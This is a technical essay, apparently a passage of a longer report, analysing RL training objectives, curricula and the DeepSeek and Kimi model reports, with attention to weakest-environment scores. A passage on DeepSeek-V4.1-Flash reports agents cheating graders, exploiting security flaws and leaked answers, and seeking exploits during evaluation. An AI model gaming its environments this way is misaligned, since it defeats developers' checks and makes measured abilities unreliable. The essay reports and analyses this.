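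The simulation also shows why a higher weight need not mean a larger update. In that model, a success rate $p$ near 0 or 1 is hard to move, and the full update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ under the plain mean and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO. Both are largest at 50%, so prompts of medium difficulty get the largest updates under either method. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets about one twenty-fifth of the update of a 50% prompt under the plain mean and one-fifth under GRPO. Under the logarithm, it would get about twice the update of a 50% prompt.

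### Groups without a success

These formulas assume very large groups. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 1%, the chance that every rollout fails, so that the group gives no signal, is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. Getting a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 300 rollouts. In general, a group of $G$ rollouts with success rate $p$ gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where the first term covers groups in which every rollout succeeds.

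Under the plain mean, small groups add noise but do not change the relative weights. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, most groups give no learning signal, but the few that contain a success make up for them on average. Dividing by the standard deviation limits how much those few groups can make up. A lone success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the model's true success rate is 1% or 0.001%. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact weight for a group of $G$ rollouts, which levels off at $\sqrt{G-1}$ as the success rate $p$ approaches zero, instead of growing without limit.

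The last four columns below give the weight on a small improvement in $p$.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no signal | Plain mean | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, 16 rollouts | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 19% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 50% | under 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 19% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 85% | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

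Silent groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups would give no signal with 8 rollouts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt on 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick count all of these as silent at any group size. That is too pessimistic for some of the unsolved problems, since 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%.

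*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that more attempts can recover a signal. On a set of maths prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a success rate of 26.5% with one attempt, but it solved 81.3% of the prompts at least once in 256 attempts. The model can therefore solve many of the tasks that look impossible in a group of 16 attempts, though only rarely.

### Dynamic sampling

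*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards silent groups. It uses 16 rollouts per prompt and keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results, a step called dynamic sampling. The developers mainly worried that the effective batch size would shrink as the model mastered more prompts. The model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42% to 50% when they added dynamic sampling to their other changes. In Okonkwo and colleagues' comparison, dynamic sampling needed 2.4 to 2.9 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates, and raised average accuracy over six maths benchmarks by about 1.6 points.

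Okonkwo and colleagues prove that dynamic sampling's filter makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model can never learn difficult prompts if the filter systematically discards them, but the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, and their prompts can be sampled again. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time passes the filter about 15% of the time. Small groups cause the neglect of hard prompts, which occurs with or without the filter.

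The filter changes each environment's share of the batch. Suppose two environments supply equal numbers of prompts, and 85% of groups are silent in the first but only 5% in the second. After the filter removes the silent groups, the first environment makes up just 14% of the batch. A developer who had assigned it half of the training would not get that share. Ramesh and colleagues correct this with a special sampler.

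Xiong and colleagues prefer to give hard prompts more attempts. If the model tries each prompt until it has a fixed number of successes and then learns from those, it follows the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate. This weights the gradient of $p$ for each prompt by $1/p$. But at a success rate of 1%, each success takes 100 attempts on average. To reduce the number of attempts, one version of the method makes the number of rollouts proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, within set limits, and supplies the other factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$ by scaling the advantage.

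### Filters, samplers and curricula

Okonkwo and colleagues show that every rule for sampling prompts by their success rate $p$ implies its own objective. The total weight on an improvement in $p$ is the rule's sampling weight multiplied by the algorithm's weight, so common practices can be classified by which success rates they shift that weight toward.

| Practice | Where the weight moves |
|---|---|
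| Drop tasks the model never solved in a trial run | Away from the worst tasks |
| Discard groups with identical rewards | Nowhere, compared with ordinary GRPO |
| Sample in proportion to the failure rate, $1-p$ | Towards the worst tasks, but mildly |
| Raise difficulty after mastery | Towards harder problems where the model is strong |
| Replay observed failures | Towards the worst tasks, if later attempts sometimes succeed |
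| Amplify rare successes | Towards hard tasks, once a success appears |
| Sample in proportion to $p(1-p)$ | Away from both the worst and the best tasks |

Dropping unsolved tasks has the strongest effect because it reduces their weight to zero. DeepSeek, for instance, kept only synthetic tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes broken tasks, but it also has a 37% chance of removing a sound task that the model solves 1% of the time. If a filter removes every task in an environment, the density-ratio bound no longer covers that environment.

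The Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained its Kimi models by sampling tasks in proportion to their failure rate. This favours hard tasks, but a task the model never solves comes up only twice as often as one it solves half the time. Combined with the plain mean, the rule implies the objective $p - p^2/2$, in which each further gain in the success rate $p$ counts for less. The rule does not prevent silent groups, so many of the extra attempts may go to tasks that teach the model nothing.

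Raising difficulty after mastery replaces problems the model has learned with harder ones, but it may not help in the environment where the model is weakest. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) raises an environment's difficulty once the model reaches 90% accuracy at its current highest level, but samples all environments equally often. If the model never masters an environment's easiest level, that environment stays at that level and gets no extra training.

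Replaying failures gives the model more chances at tasks it got wrong, whereas prioritised replay by success rate can favour tasks of intermediate difficulty. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) reports a small experiment with the second method in which, after 250 steps, the sampler had classed many problems as unsolvable and none as solved.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a method that uses dynamic sampling and also amplifies rare successes by giving correct answers to hard prompts a larger advantage. Like any method that rescales the advantage, it affects only groups in which the model has succeeded at least once.

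### Why a curriculum of learnable tasks is not a worst-case objective

Many curricula choose the tasks the model can currently learn most from. A common measure of learnability is $p(1-p)$, the variance of the reward for a task with success rate $p$, which is highest when the model solves the task half the time. If tasks are sampled in proportion to this measure, a task with a 50% success rate comes up about five times as often as one with 5%. A worst-case objective would put all the weight on the harder task.

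With the plain mean, this sampling rule implies the objective $p^2/2 - p^3/3$. Below a success rate of 50%, each gain counts for more than the one before it. Raising a task from 40% to 41% is worth about five times as much as raising one from 5% to 6%. With the logarithm, each gain counts for less than the one before it, so the logarithm favours weak tasks.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) shows how strongly such a method can concentrate training. Over 500 steps, 89% of its draws were prompts that the untrained model had solved three, four or five times in eight, which made up 18% of the pool. Prompts that the model had never solved or always solved made up 51% of the pool but 0.3% of the draws. Compared with uniform sampling, the curriculum raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 41.9% and the chance of 16 successes in a row from 14.1% to 15.9%. The chance of at least one success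 in 16 attempts stayed at about 75%, so the curriculum made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not increase the number it could solve.

A learnability curriculum may reach the hard tasks later, as practice on easier ones makes them learnable. In this experiment, the draws did move towards harder prompts within the middle range. The share of prompts that the model had at first solved three times in eight rose from 22% to 35%. But a task with a success rate near zero gets almost no training until progress elsewhere raises that rate, which the curriculum does not guarantee. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a small constant to each prompt's sampling weight so that every prompt can still be drawn. With its default setting, a prompt the model never solves still comes up only one-eleventh as often as one it solves half the time.

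Concentrating on the hardest tasks has drawbacks too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard reasoning problems mostly improved results on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but the model forgot easier problems if this training continued for too long. In a small image-classification experiment where they controlled all the training, reinforcement learning on rare classes at first increased the share of images that the network could label correctly within $k$ attempts, but that share later fell as the network forgot the common classes.

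A developer can avoid part of this conflict by separating the choice of environment from the choice of task. The developer can use a worst-case objective to set how much training each environment gets, and a learnability rule to choose the tasks within it. The environment where the model does worst would then get more training, mostly on problems that the model sometimes solves. This fails if the model solves nothing there. The developer then needs easier tasks, more attempts or examples of correct solutions before reinforcement learning can begin.

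## DeepSeek's reports, from R1 to V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek has changed what it trains on with each major release since January 2025. R1 learned from questions it answered in a single reply. V3.2 added tools and synthetic environments, V4 divided the reinforcement learning among specialist models, and V4.1-Flash added simulated business software and a range of harnesses. DeepSeek does not describe a worst-case objective for any of these models, and it never gives the score in the weakest environment as a headline result. But for V3.2 and V4.1-Flash, it reports some results in enough detail for readers to find the lowest score.

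### R1: many questions, no tools

The reinforcement-learning data in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) included maths and programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, 66,000 general requests and 12,000 questions that tested for harmful answers. Rules checked the maths answers, test cases checked the programs, and two reward models scored the general requests. R1's breadth was mostly in its tasks, because the setting hardly changed apart from the scoring method. The model read a question, wrote an answer and received a score.

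The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after each stage of training. The last stage trained the model on reasoning problems for 1,700 steps, adding general requests only for the final 400 because longer training against a reward model could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. During this stage, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. Adding general requests at the end did little damage elsewhere, since only three of 20 benchmarks fell, with the largest drop from 66.9 to 63.7 on Chinese factual questions.

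R1 compares less favourably with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone. R1 did better on most of the 20 benchmarks but worse on six. It scored 78.8 on a Chinese maths olympiad, against 88.1 for R1-Zero. The mixture of tasks probably did not cause this drop, because the score had already fallen to 58.0 soon after DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable example solutions. Later training recovered only part of the loss.

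Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1's training was narrow. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and putting worked examples in the prompt consistently made its performance worse. It had little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. The team expected the lack of tool use to be easy to fix, since building an environment for it "is not hard".

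### V3.2: building 1,827 environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes four kinds of agent tasks. The shares below are by number of tasks, out of 85,267. DeepSeek doesn't state how much training each kind received.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real web search | Synthetic |
| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | Real repositories and tools | Extracted from the internet |
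| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real Jupyter notebooks | Extracted from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The 1,827 synthetic environments average 2.4 tasks each and supply only about one task in 20. The code-repair tasks run in tens of thousands of software set-ups, which DeepSeek also calls environments. Many of these set-ups would count as new tasks rather than new environments in Zhang and colleagues' terms, because the model reads files, edits them and runs tests in much the same way each time.

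An AI agent built the general environments automatically. In the trip-planning example, the process works like this:

1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a travel itinerary, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects data on cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for that database, 15 of them for the trip planner.
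3. It proposes a simple task, along with one program that solves it and another that checks the solution. The solving program may do calculations and call the tools but may not read the database directly, so the task must be solvable with the tools the model will have.
4. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until it passes.
5. The agent then makes the task harder step by step and updates both programs. If the existing tools are no longer enough, it adds new ones.

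Such tasks can be hard. In the published trip request, for example, the price of the second night's hotel determines which of three sets of limits applies to that day's restaurants and attraction.

DeepSeek then kept only the tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. For search, DeepSeek instead generated several candidate answers to each question and kept the question only if the reference answer was correct and every candidate was wrong.

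The remaining general tasks were still difficult. On a random sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the experimental release that preceded V3.2, solved 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four attempts, compared with 62% and 82% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's model therefore still had much to learn from these tasks.

### Does training on synthetic tasks carry over?

DeepSeek tested this with an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of the training to see what they contribute. It took V3.2 as it was before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic general tasks, with extended reasoning turned off. Scores rose on τ²-bench, the customer-service test, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two tests of working with external software through a common protocol. DeepSeek calls the gains substantial and plots them, but doesn't state their size in the text. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training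 covered only search and code, showed no improvement on these tests.

This is evidence that the choice of environments matters. Search and code tasks are plentiful and varied, but training on them apparently did not teach the model to use an airline's booking functions. This fits the theoretical point that variety helps when the right feature varies.

However, the comparison can't show that the number of environments matters, because DeepSeek did not train models on different numbers of synthetic environments while holding the number of tasks and steps fixed. It used 1,827 environments, but perhaps 50 would have been enough. The gains may also reflect practice at the test format, since in both the synthetic tasks and the tests the model calls unfamiliar functions to satisfy a request.

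The two models also differ in more than their environments. V3.2-Exp is an earlier release, not a second run from the same starting point, and its reinforcement learning also included reasoning problems and training on human preferences. DeepSeek does not match the two runs for compute. The ablation also omits the reverse test of whether training on synthetic tasks alone helps or harms search and coding. A broad mixture could raise the three tool-use scores while lowering others, and this experiment would not show it.

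### One average, three categories

DeepSeek claims that V3.2 generalises to unfamiliar tools. The best result behind this claim is the model's average of 80.3 on τ²-bench, from scores of 96.2 for telecoms, 81.1 for retail and only 63.8 for airlines.

An airline that relied on the average would expect the agent to fail on about 20% of requests, but the agent failed on 36% of the benchmark's airline tasks. With three equally weighted categories, the density-ratio bound allows a failure rate of up to 59%, so the average alone gives the airline very little assurance.

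DeepSeek's comparison gives only overall scores for other models, which can't help show whether the airline tasks are simply harder. GPT-5 scored 80.2 overall, almost the same as V3.2, but either model could be much better than the other on airline requests. V3.2 also played the customer in these tests, which may have made the conversations easier or harder than they would be with real people.

V3.2 completed fewer than half the tasks on each of the other unfamiliar benchmarks: 45.9% on MCP-Universe, 38.0% on MCP-Mark and 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon. It still outscored the other open models in the comparison, which gives some support to DeepSeek's claim that skills transferred. DeepSeek also reports that V3.2 often rechecked its own work until it ran out of context, especially on the MCP-Mark tasks that use GitHub or control a web browser.

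Changing the harness made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 with DeepSeek's internal harness, Claude Code and Roo Code, and stayed in that range with extended reasoning turned off. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.4 with Claude Code and reasoning on, but 39.3 with the Terminus harness and reasoning off. Most of this gap comes from the reasoning, since Claude Code scored only 37.1 without it. But V3.2's rules for discarding old reasoning are incompatible with Terminus, so Terminus users still get the lower score.

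### V4: separate specialists, one student

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes the post-training data only in general terms, as question-and-answer pairs produced by researchers, with a small portion potentially based on user input. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers the training in much more detail but has no table of agent tasks like the one for V3.2.

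DeepSeek had already used specialist models to train V3.2, one for each of six domains, including mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists generated examples for fine-tuning a single model. DeepSeek then trained that model with reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. It said at the time that this joint stage balanced performance across the domains and avoided the forgetting that often occurs when a model trains on one domain after another.

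For V4, DeepSeek dropped the joint stage. Each specialist first learns from examples in its own domain and then goes through GRPO with prompts and rewards for that domain. More than ten specialists then act as teachers for one student model, in a process called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own response to a prompt, and at each step the training compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token, or piece of text, with those of the relevant teacher. The loss is

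$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when student and teacher agree, and it grows when the student favours continuations that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose a travel agent must either check a hotel's price or book at once. The teacher gives checking a probability of 90%, and the student gives each option 50%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to check.

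This changes what a broad mixture can do. In joint reinforcement learning, one model has to find behaviour that earns rewards across all the environments. Each V4 specialist trains only in its own domain's environments, so the pressure to learn general strategies, such as trying a second approach after an error, acts within each domain rather than across them. The agent specialist may still train in thousands of environments, but its rewards no longer compete with those for mathematics. The student trains on every domain, but by imitating its teachers, so no reward shows whether a habit learned from one teacher works in another's domain.

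Separate training partly protects weak domains. A large gain in mathematics can't make up for a failing coding specialist, because the coding specialist has its own objective. Distillation also lets the student learn when all its attempts fail, since it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. The teacher must know how to do the task, though, and GRPO gives it no training signal on tasks it never solves.

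DeepSeek faces the trade-off between domains again when it combines the teachers. The loss is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from each teacher, and DeepSeek says the weights typically depend on each specialist's relative importance. With ten equally weighted teachers, a student with a divergence of 0.05 from nine of them and 0.55 from the tenth has an average of 0.10. Its loss is lower than that of a student with a divergence of 0.11 from all ten, although it copies the tenth teacher much less well. A student with enough capacity could avoid this trade-off by matching every teacher.

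DeepSeek says it made the change because distillation avoids the loss of performance "often encountered" when developers merge models' weights or use mixed reinforcement learning. This fits poorly with its earlier praise for the joint stage in V3.2. DeepSeek reports no direct comparison of the two methods, and its results tables compare V4 with other companies' models but not with V4's own teachers. Comparing the student with the best specialist in each domain would have shown most directly whether performance fell in any of them.

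DeepSeek cites V4-Pro's scores of 73.6 on MCPAtlas and 51.8 on Toolathlon as evidence of generalisation, since both benchmarks involve a wide range of tools. It concludes that the model also performs well outside DeepSeek's internal frameworks. The scores support that, but both are averages, so the model could still fail completely on a particular service.

### V4.1-Flash: simulated software and replayed failures

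With *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek shifted its effort from improving algorithms to improving training material. It says it kept the optimisation procedure fixed, and it attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its synthetic data and environments.

V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, up from 54.4 for V4-Flash, and 30.0 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 7.6. But it also has a new architecture, nearly twice as many parameters and new pre-training data, so these gains can't all be credited to post-training. Within post-training, DeepSeek increased scale, diversity and verifiability together, along with the number of rollouts, and it reports no experiment that changes diversity alone. Either better checking of tasks or more practice on the same kinds of task could account for much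 of the improvement.

DeepSeek defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. It trains a model to build such tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. For general agents, DeepSeek starts from records that employees and partner companies voluntarily share after using the model at work. It then builds mocked tools that imitate the input formats, outputs and constraints of real business software, so a model can practise on a booking system, for example, without charging a real card.

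Employees also submit cases in which the model failed. DeepSeek rebuilds the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions that led to each failure, then trains the model on the reconstruction. For coding tasks, DeepSeek similarly selects work sessions that were very complex or in which the model did badly. Several agents attempt each new coding task, another checks it for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard.

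In the four releases, the replay of failures comes closest to worst-case training. It shifts training towards cases from actual use that the model gets wrong. It still falls short of maximising performance in the weakest environment, because DeepSeek does not describe a rule that gives that environment the most weight or continues training until it improves. The replay also depends on someone noticing and reporting the failure, so a hospital's software would contribute no cases if no employee or partner used it.

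The final stage is again on-policy distillation, now with more than 40 teachers. DeepSeek tracks the model's capabilities throughout and may change the data mixture or the set of teachers in response. Such changes could help a lagging domain, much as group DRO would, but DeepSeek doesn't say what triggers them.

More capable agents are also harder to verify. DeepSeek says it often saw agents trying to cheat or accidentally crashing their environments during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some attempts involved answers leaking from the services that supply software packages. DeepSeek restricted file and network access and counted a crash as a failed attempt. Even in its final tests, with internet access restricted, it saw models looking for exploits. A wider set of environments gives an agent more graders to exploit, so some of the measured breadth could come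 from cheating.

### Eight harness configurations

DeepSeek also varied the harness during reinforcement learning. It trained jointly across several versions of Claude Code, and across a group that included OpenCode, Pi and two modes of its own DeepSeek Harness. It then merged the weights of models from different runs and continued training from the merged model. Performance rose with more training whether DeepSeek used one harness or several.

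To test the finished model, DeepSeek held the weights and tasks fixed and changed only the harness.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named as a training harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 | Yes |
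| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 | Yes |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 | Yes |

The average score is 69.0 on DeepSWE, with a minimum of 65.5, and 87.0 on Terminal-Bench, with a minimum of 84.1. DeepSeek describes this as robust performance, and the model does not collapse in any of the eight. But its headline scores, 74.2 and 90.6, are the highest in each column. DeepSWE's official set-up calls for mini-SWE, so DeepSeek did not just pick the best result there. Moving from the best harness to the worst raises the failure rate from 25.8% to 34.5% on DeepSWE and from 9.4% to 15.9% on Terminal-Bench, an increase of about 70% on the latter.

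V4.1-Flash's score of 74.2 was marginally higher than Claude Opus 5's 74.0. With any of five of the eight configurations, V4.1-Flash would have scored below 70. Claude Opus 5 might also score lower in other harnesses, but DeepSeek gives only one score for it.

DeepSeek names six of these eight configurations among the harnesses it used in training, and its list for the mixed group may be incomplete. Of the two it doesn't name, mini-SWE gives the best DeepSWE result and Codex nearly the worst. Training may help explain the gap, because it included the Minimal mode, which is very close to mini-SWE. Both give the model a single command-line tool. Codex has a different set of tools, and DeepSeek had to adapt their format for the test.

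Updating a single harness changed scores much less. Across four versions of Claude Code, scores varied by 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench, so this evidence gives customers little reason to worry about routine updates.

DeepSeek says the results across harnesses are consistent with the diversity of its training data. They are, but a model trained in only one harness might have shown the same spread. DeepSeek would need to test such a model in the same eight configurations, with equal compute, to find out whether training in more harnesses raises the lowest score.

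## Reports from Kimi, Qwen and other open-model developers

Other developers of open models have broadened their training much as DeepSeek did. Moonshot AI's Kimi series began with problems that the model answered directly, then added thousands of tools, images and software environments. Alibaba's Qwen team and NVIDIA have also moved to broad training mixtures. The objectives these developers describe are averages, and their reports seldom show how a model would have done with fewer environments. A few reports give scores by category, or before and after one stage of training, and these are the most useful for judging the effect of breadth.

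### Kimi K2: imitating agents with 23,000 tools

Moonshot trained its k1.5 model, released in January 2025, on easier problems before harder ones and sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate. For K2, released six months later, it turned to training agents. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a collection of more than 23,000 tools. Over 3,000 are real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A language model generated the other 20,000, starting with broad categories such as financial trading and robot control and then moving to specific applications within them.

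Moonshot then created thousands of agents by writing different system prompts and giving each agent its own combination of tools. Each agent got tasks ranging from simple to complex, with a rubric defining success. Simulated users with different personalities talked to the agent, and a simulator responded to its tool calls. If an agent booked a hotel room, for example, the simulator kept track of the booking in later steps. It also made some calls fail or only partly succeed. A language model graded each attempt against the rubric. For coding, where realism mattered more, Moonshot used real software and tests.

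This mixture is very broad, but K2 learned from it by imitation. Moonshot kept only the successful attempts and fine-tuned K2 on them, so a task that no attempt solved contributed nothing, as happens when a developer filters unsolved tasks out of reinforcement learning. The training data could include examples of an agent recovering from a failed call, but at this stage K2 was never penalised for failing to recover from one.

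*Kimi-Researcher*, Moonshot AI's account of a search agent, argues that fine-tuning data are so closely tied to particular versions of tools that models generalise poorly when the tools change, and that reinforcement learning adapts better. K2 was also fine-tuned on such data, but their variety may reduce the problem, since a model that sees thousands of tools can't do well by memorising one version of one of them. Moonshot says the data significantly improved K2's use of tools, but it doesn't compare K2 with a version trained to imitate agents with only 1,000 tools.

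### The objective behind K2's reinforcement learning

After the imitation stage, Moonshot trained K2 with reinforcement learning on maths, science, logic puzzles, programming, software repair, instruction following and safety. For maths, science and logic, it tagged problems by subject and added more from subjects with poor coverage. It also tested the fine-tuned model on each of these problems and kept only those of moderate difficulty, which removed the ones the model did worst on.

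K2's training objective comes from k1.5. For each problem $x$, the model produces $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and a mean reward of $\bar r$. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update and $\tau$ controls how far the update can move it. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, so the mean reward is 0.25, and τ is 0.5. The squared term for a success is zero when the model has become $e^{0.75/0.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely to give that response. For a failure, it is zero when the response has become about 0.6 times as likely.

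At the start of an update, the old and new models are the same, so the logarithm is zero. The gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of the mean reward. Like DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO, the formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so the objective is close to a plain average over problems.

Many of K2's tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, K2 compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics, some of which are meant to prevent it from gaming the grader. Moonshot keeps updating K2's judgement with results from tasks with checkable answers. Self-grading lets Moonshot add creative writing or open-ended advice to the training mixture, but the reward for those tasks is only as good as K2's judgement. If K2 scores confident answers too highly, for instance, more training could make its answers more confident without making them more accurate.

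Moonshot says a primary challenge of training on more kinds of task is improving performance consistently across all domains. One of its remedies is an extra loss term that trains the model to keep imitating hand-selected examples during reinforcement learning. The company says this prevents forgetting, reduces overfitting to the "limited set of tasks" in training and substantially improves generalisation. Moonshot evidently didn't expect breadth alone to protect the model's other abilities.

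### K2's weakest category

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives K2 an overall score of 66.1 on τ²-bench, the customer-service test. It also reports how K2 and six other models scored in each of the test's three categories. All seven answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecoms | Plain average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 57.0 |
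| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 58.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 69.1 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 46.9 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.3 | 42.5 | 16.9 | 41.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 57.0 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 35.2 | 22.1 |

K2's overall score is higher than the unweighted average of its three category scores. This is probably because the benchmark has fewer tasks in airlines, K2's weakest category, so that category counts for less than a third of the total.

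The models differ much more in their lowest scores than in their highest. On retail tasks, K2 is only 1.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and 4.2 points behind GPT-4.1. On telecoms, it leads DeepSeek-V3 by 33 points and GPT-4.1 by 27. K2's scores are unusually even, with 14 points between its best and worst categories, compared with 36 for GPT-4.1. K2 scores lowest on airlines, while the other six models score lowest on telecoms, so a low airline score doesn't necessarily mean that airline tasks are harder.

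Moonshot's own table doesn't support its claim that K2 substantially outperformed all the other models on τ²-bench and ACEBench, another test of tool use. Claude Opus 4 has a higher unweighted average on τ²-bench and a slightly higher lowest category score, and GPT-4.1 scored 80.1 on ACEBench against K2's 76.5. K2 compares much better with open models. Its lowest category score on τ²-bench is 24 points above DeepSeek-V3's and 34 above Qwen3's.

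These results fit the idea that broad practice with tools improves scores in categories where a model is weak. But K2 is also larger than DeepSeek-V3 and had different pre-training and reinforcement learning. Its tool training also closely resembles the tests. Moonshot modelled K2's data pipeline partly on ACEBench's, and both K2's pipeline and τ²-bench have an agent serve a simulated user by calling functions. K2's scores are therefore better evidence that it can handle new companies and requests than that it can handle a new kind of work.

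On Terminal-Bench, K2 scored 30.0 with Moonshot's own harness and 25.0 with Terminus, which means it solved a sixth fewer tasks.

### K2.5: training on images, testing on text

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor that also handles images and video. Moonshot grouped K2.5's reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work, and each group mixed text and image problems. The loss again compares each response's reward with the mean for its problem and averages over problems, so it is another average-case objective.

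In one stage of training, Moonshot trained K2.5 on visual tasks, including locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving maths and science problems that depend on a picture. Moonshot tested the model on three text-only benchmarks before and after this stage.

| Text benchmark | Before visual training | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 84.7 | 86.4 |
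| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2, long documents | 56.7 | 58.9 |

This result is closer to a test of transfer than most in developers' reports, because it compares the same model before and after a known training stage. All three scores rose, although that stage used no text-only problems. Moonshot concludes that visual training improved textual reasoning with no observable loss of language ability.

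The gains are small, however. A gain of 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. The training also included science problems, so the improvement in science may have little to do with images. Moonshot suggests a similar explanation, that the model became more certain on questions that involve counting or extracting structured information. A comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on text would show whether the images mattered. Three benchmarks are also too few to rule out losses elsewhere.

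K2.5 also shows that extra variety can do harm. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on text alone, including programs that manipulate images. In preliminary experiments, adding worked examples with images made it much worse at visual and agent tasks. Moonshot thinks this may be because it lacked good visual examples. If so, adding a new kind of data can hurt even on tasks of that kind when the data are poor.

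Training on a narrow set of tasks can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Moonshot developed a method to shorten a model's reasoning and tried it on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. After training only on maths and programming, the model also wrote less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and its scores were slightly lower. Since training on two subjects was enough to spread this habit, a similar spread after broad training may not be due to the breadth.

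On Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, K2.5 without tools scored 31.5% on text questions and 21.3% on questions with images. Its overall score was 30.1%, which implies that about one question in seven has an image. If someone used K2.5 only for questions with images, the category where it does worse would be about seven times as common in their use as in the exam, a density ratio of about seven.

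Changing how a harness manages context can raise a score by more than any of the gains from visual training. K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. With the same weights, it scored 74.9% when the harness discarded the history each time the context grew too long.

### K3: nine models merged into one

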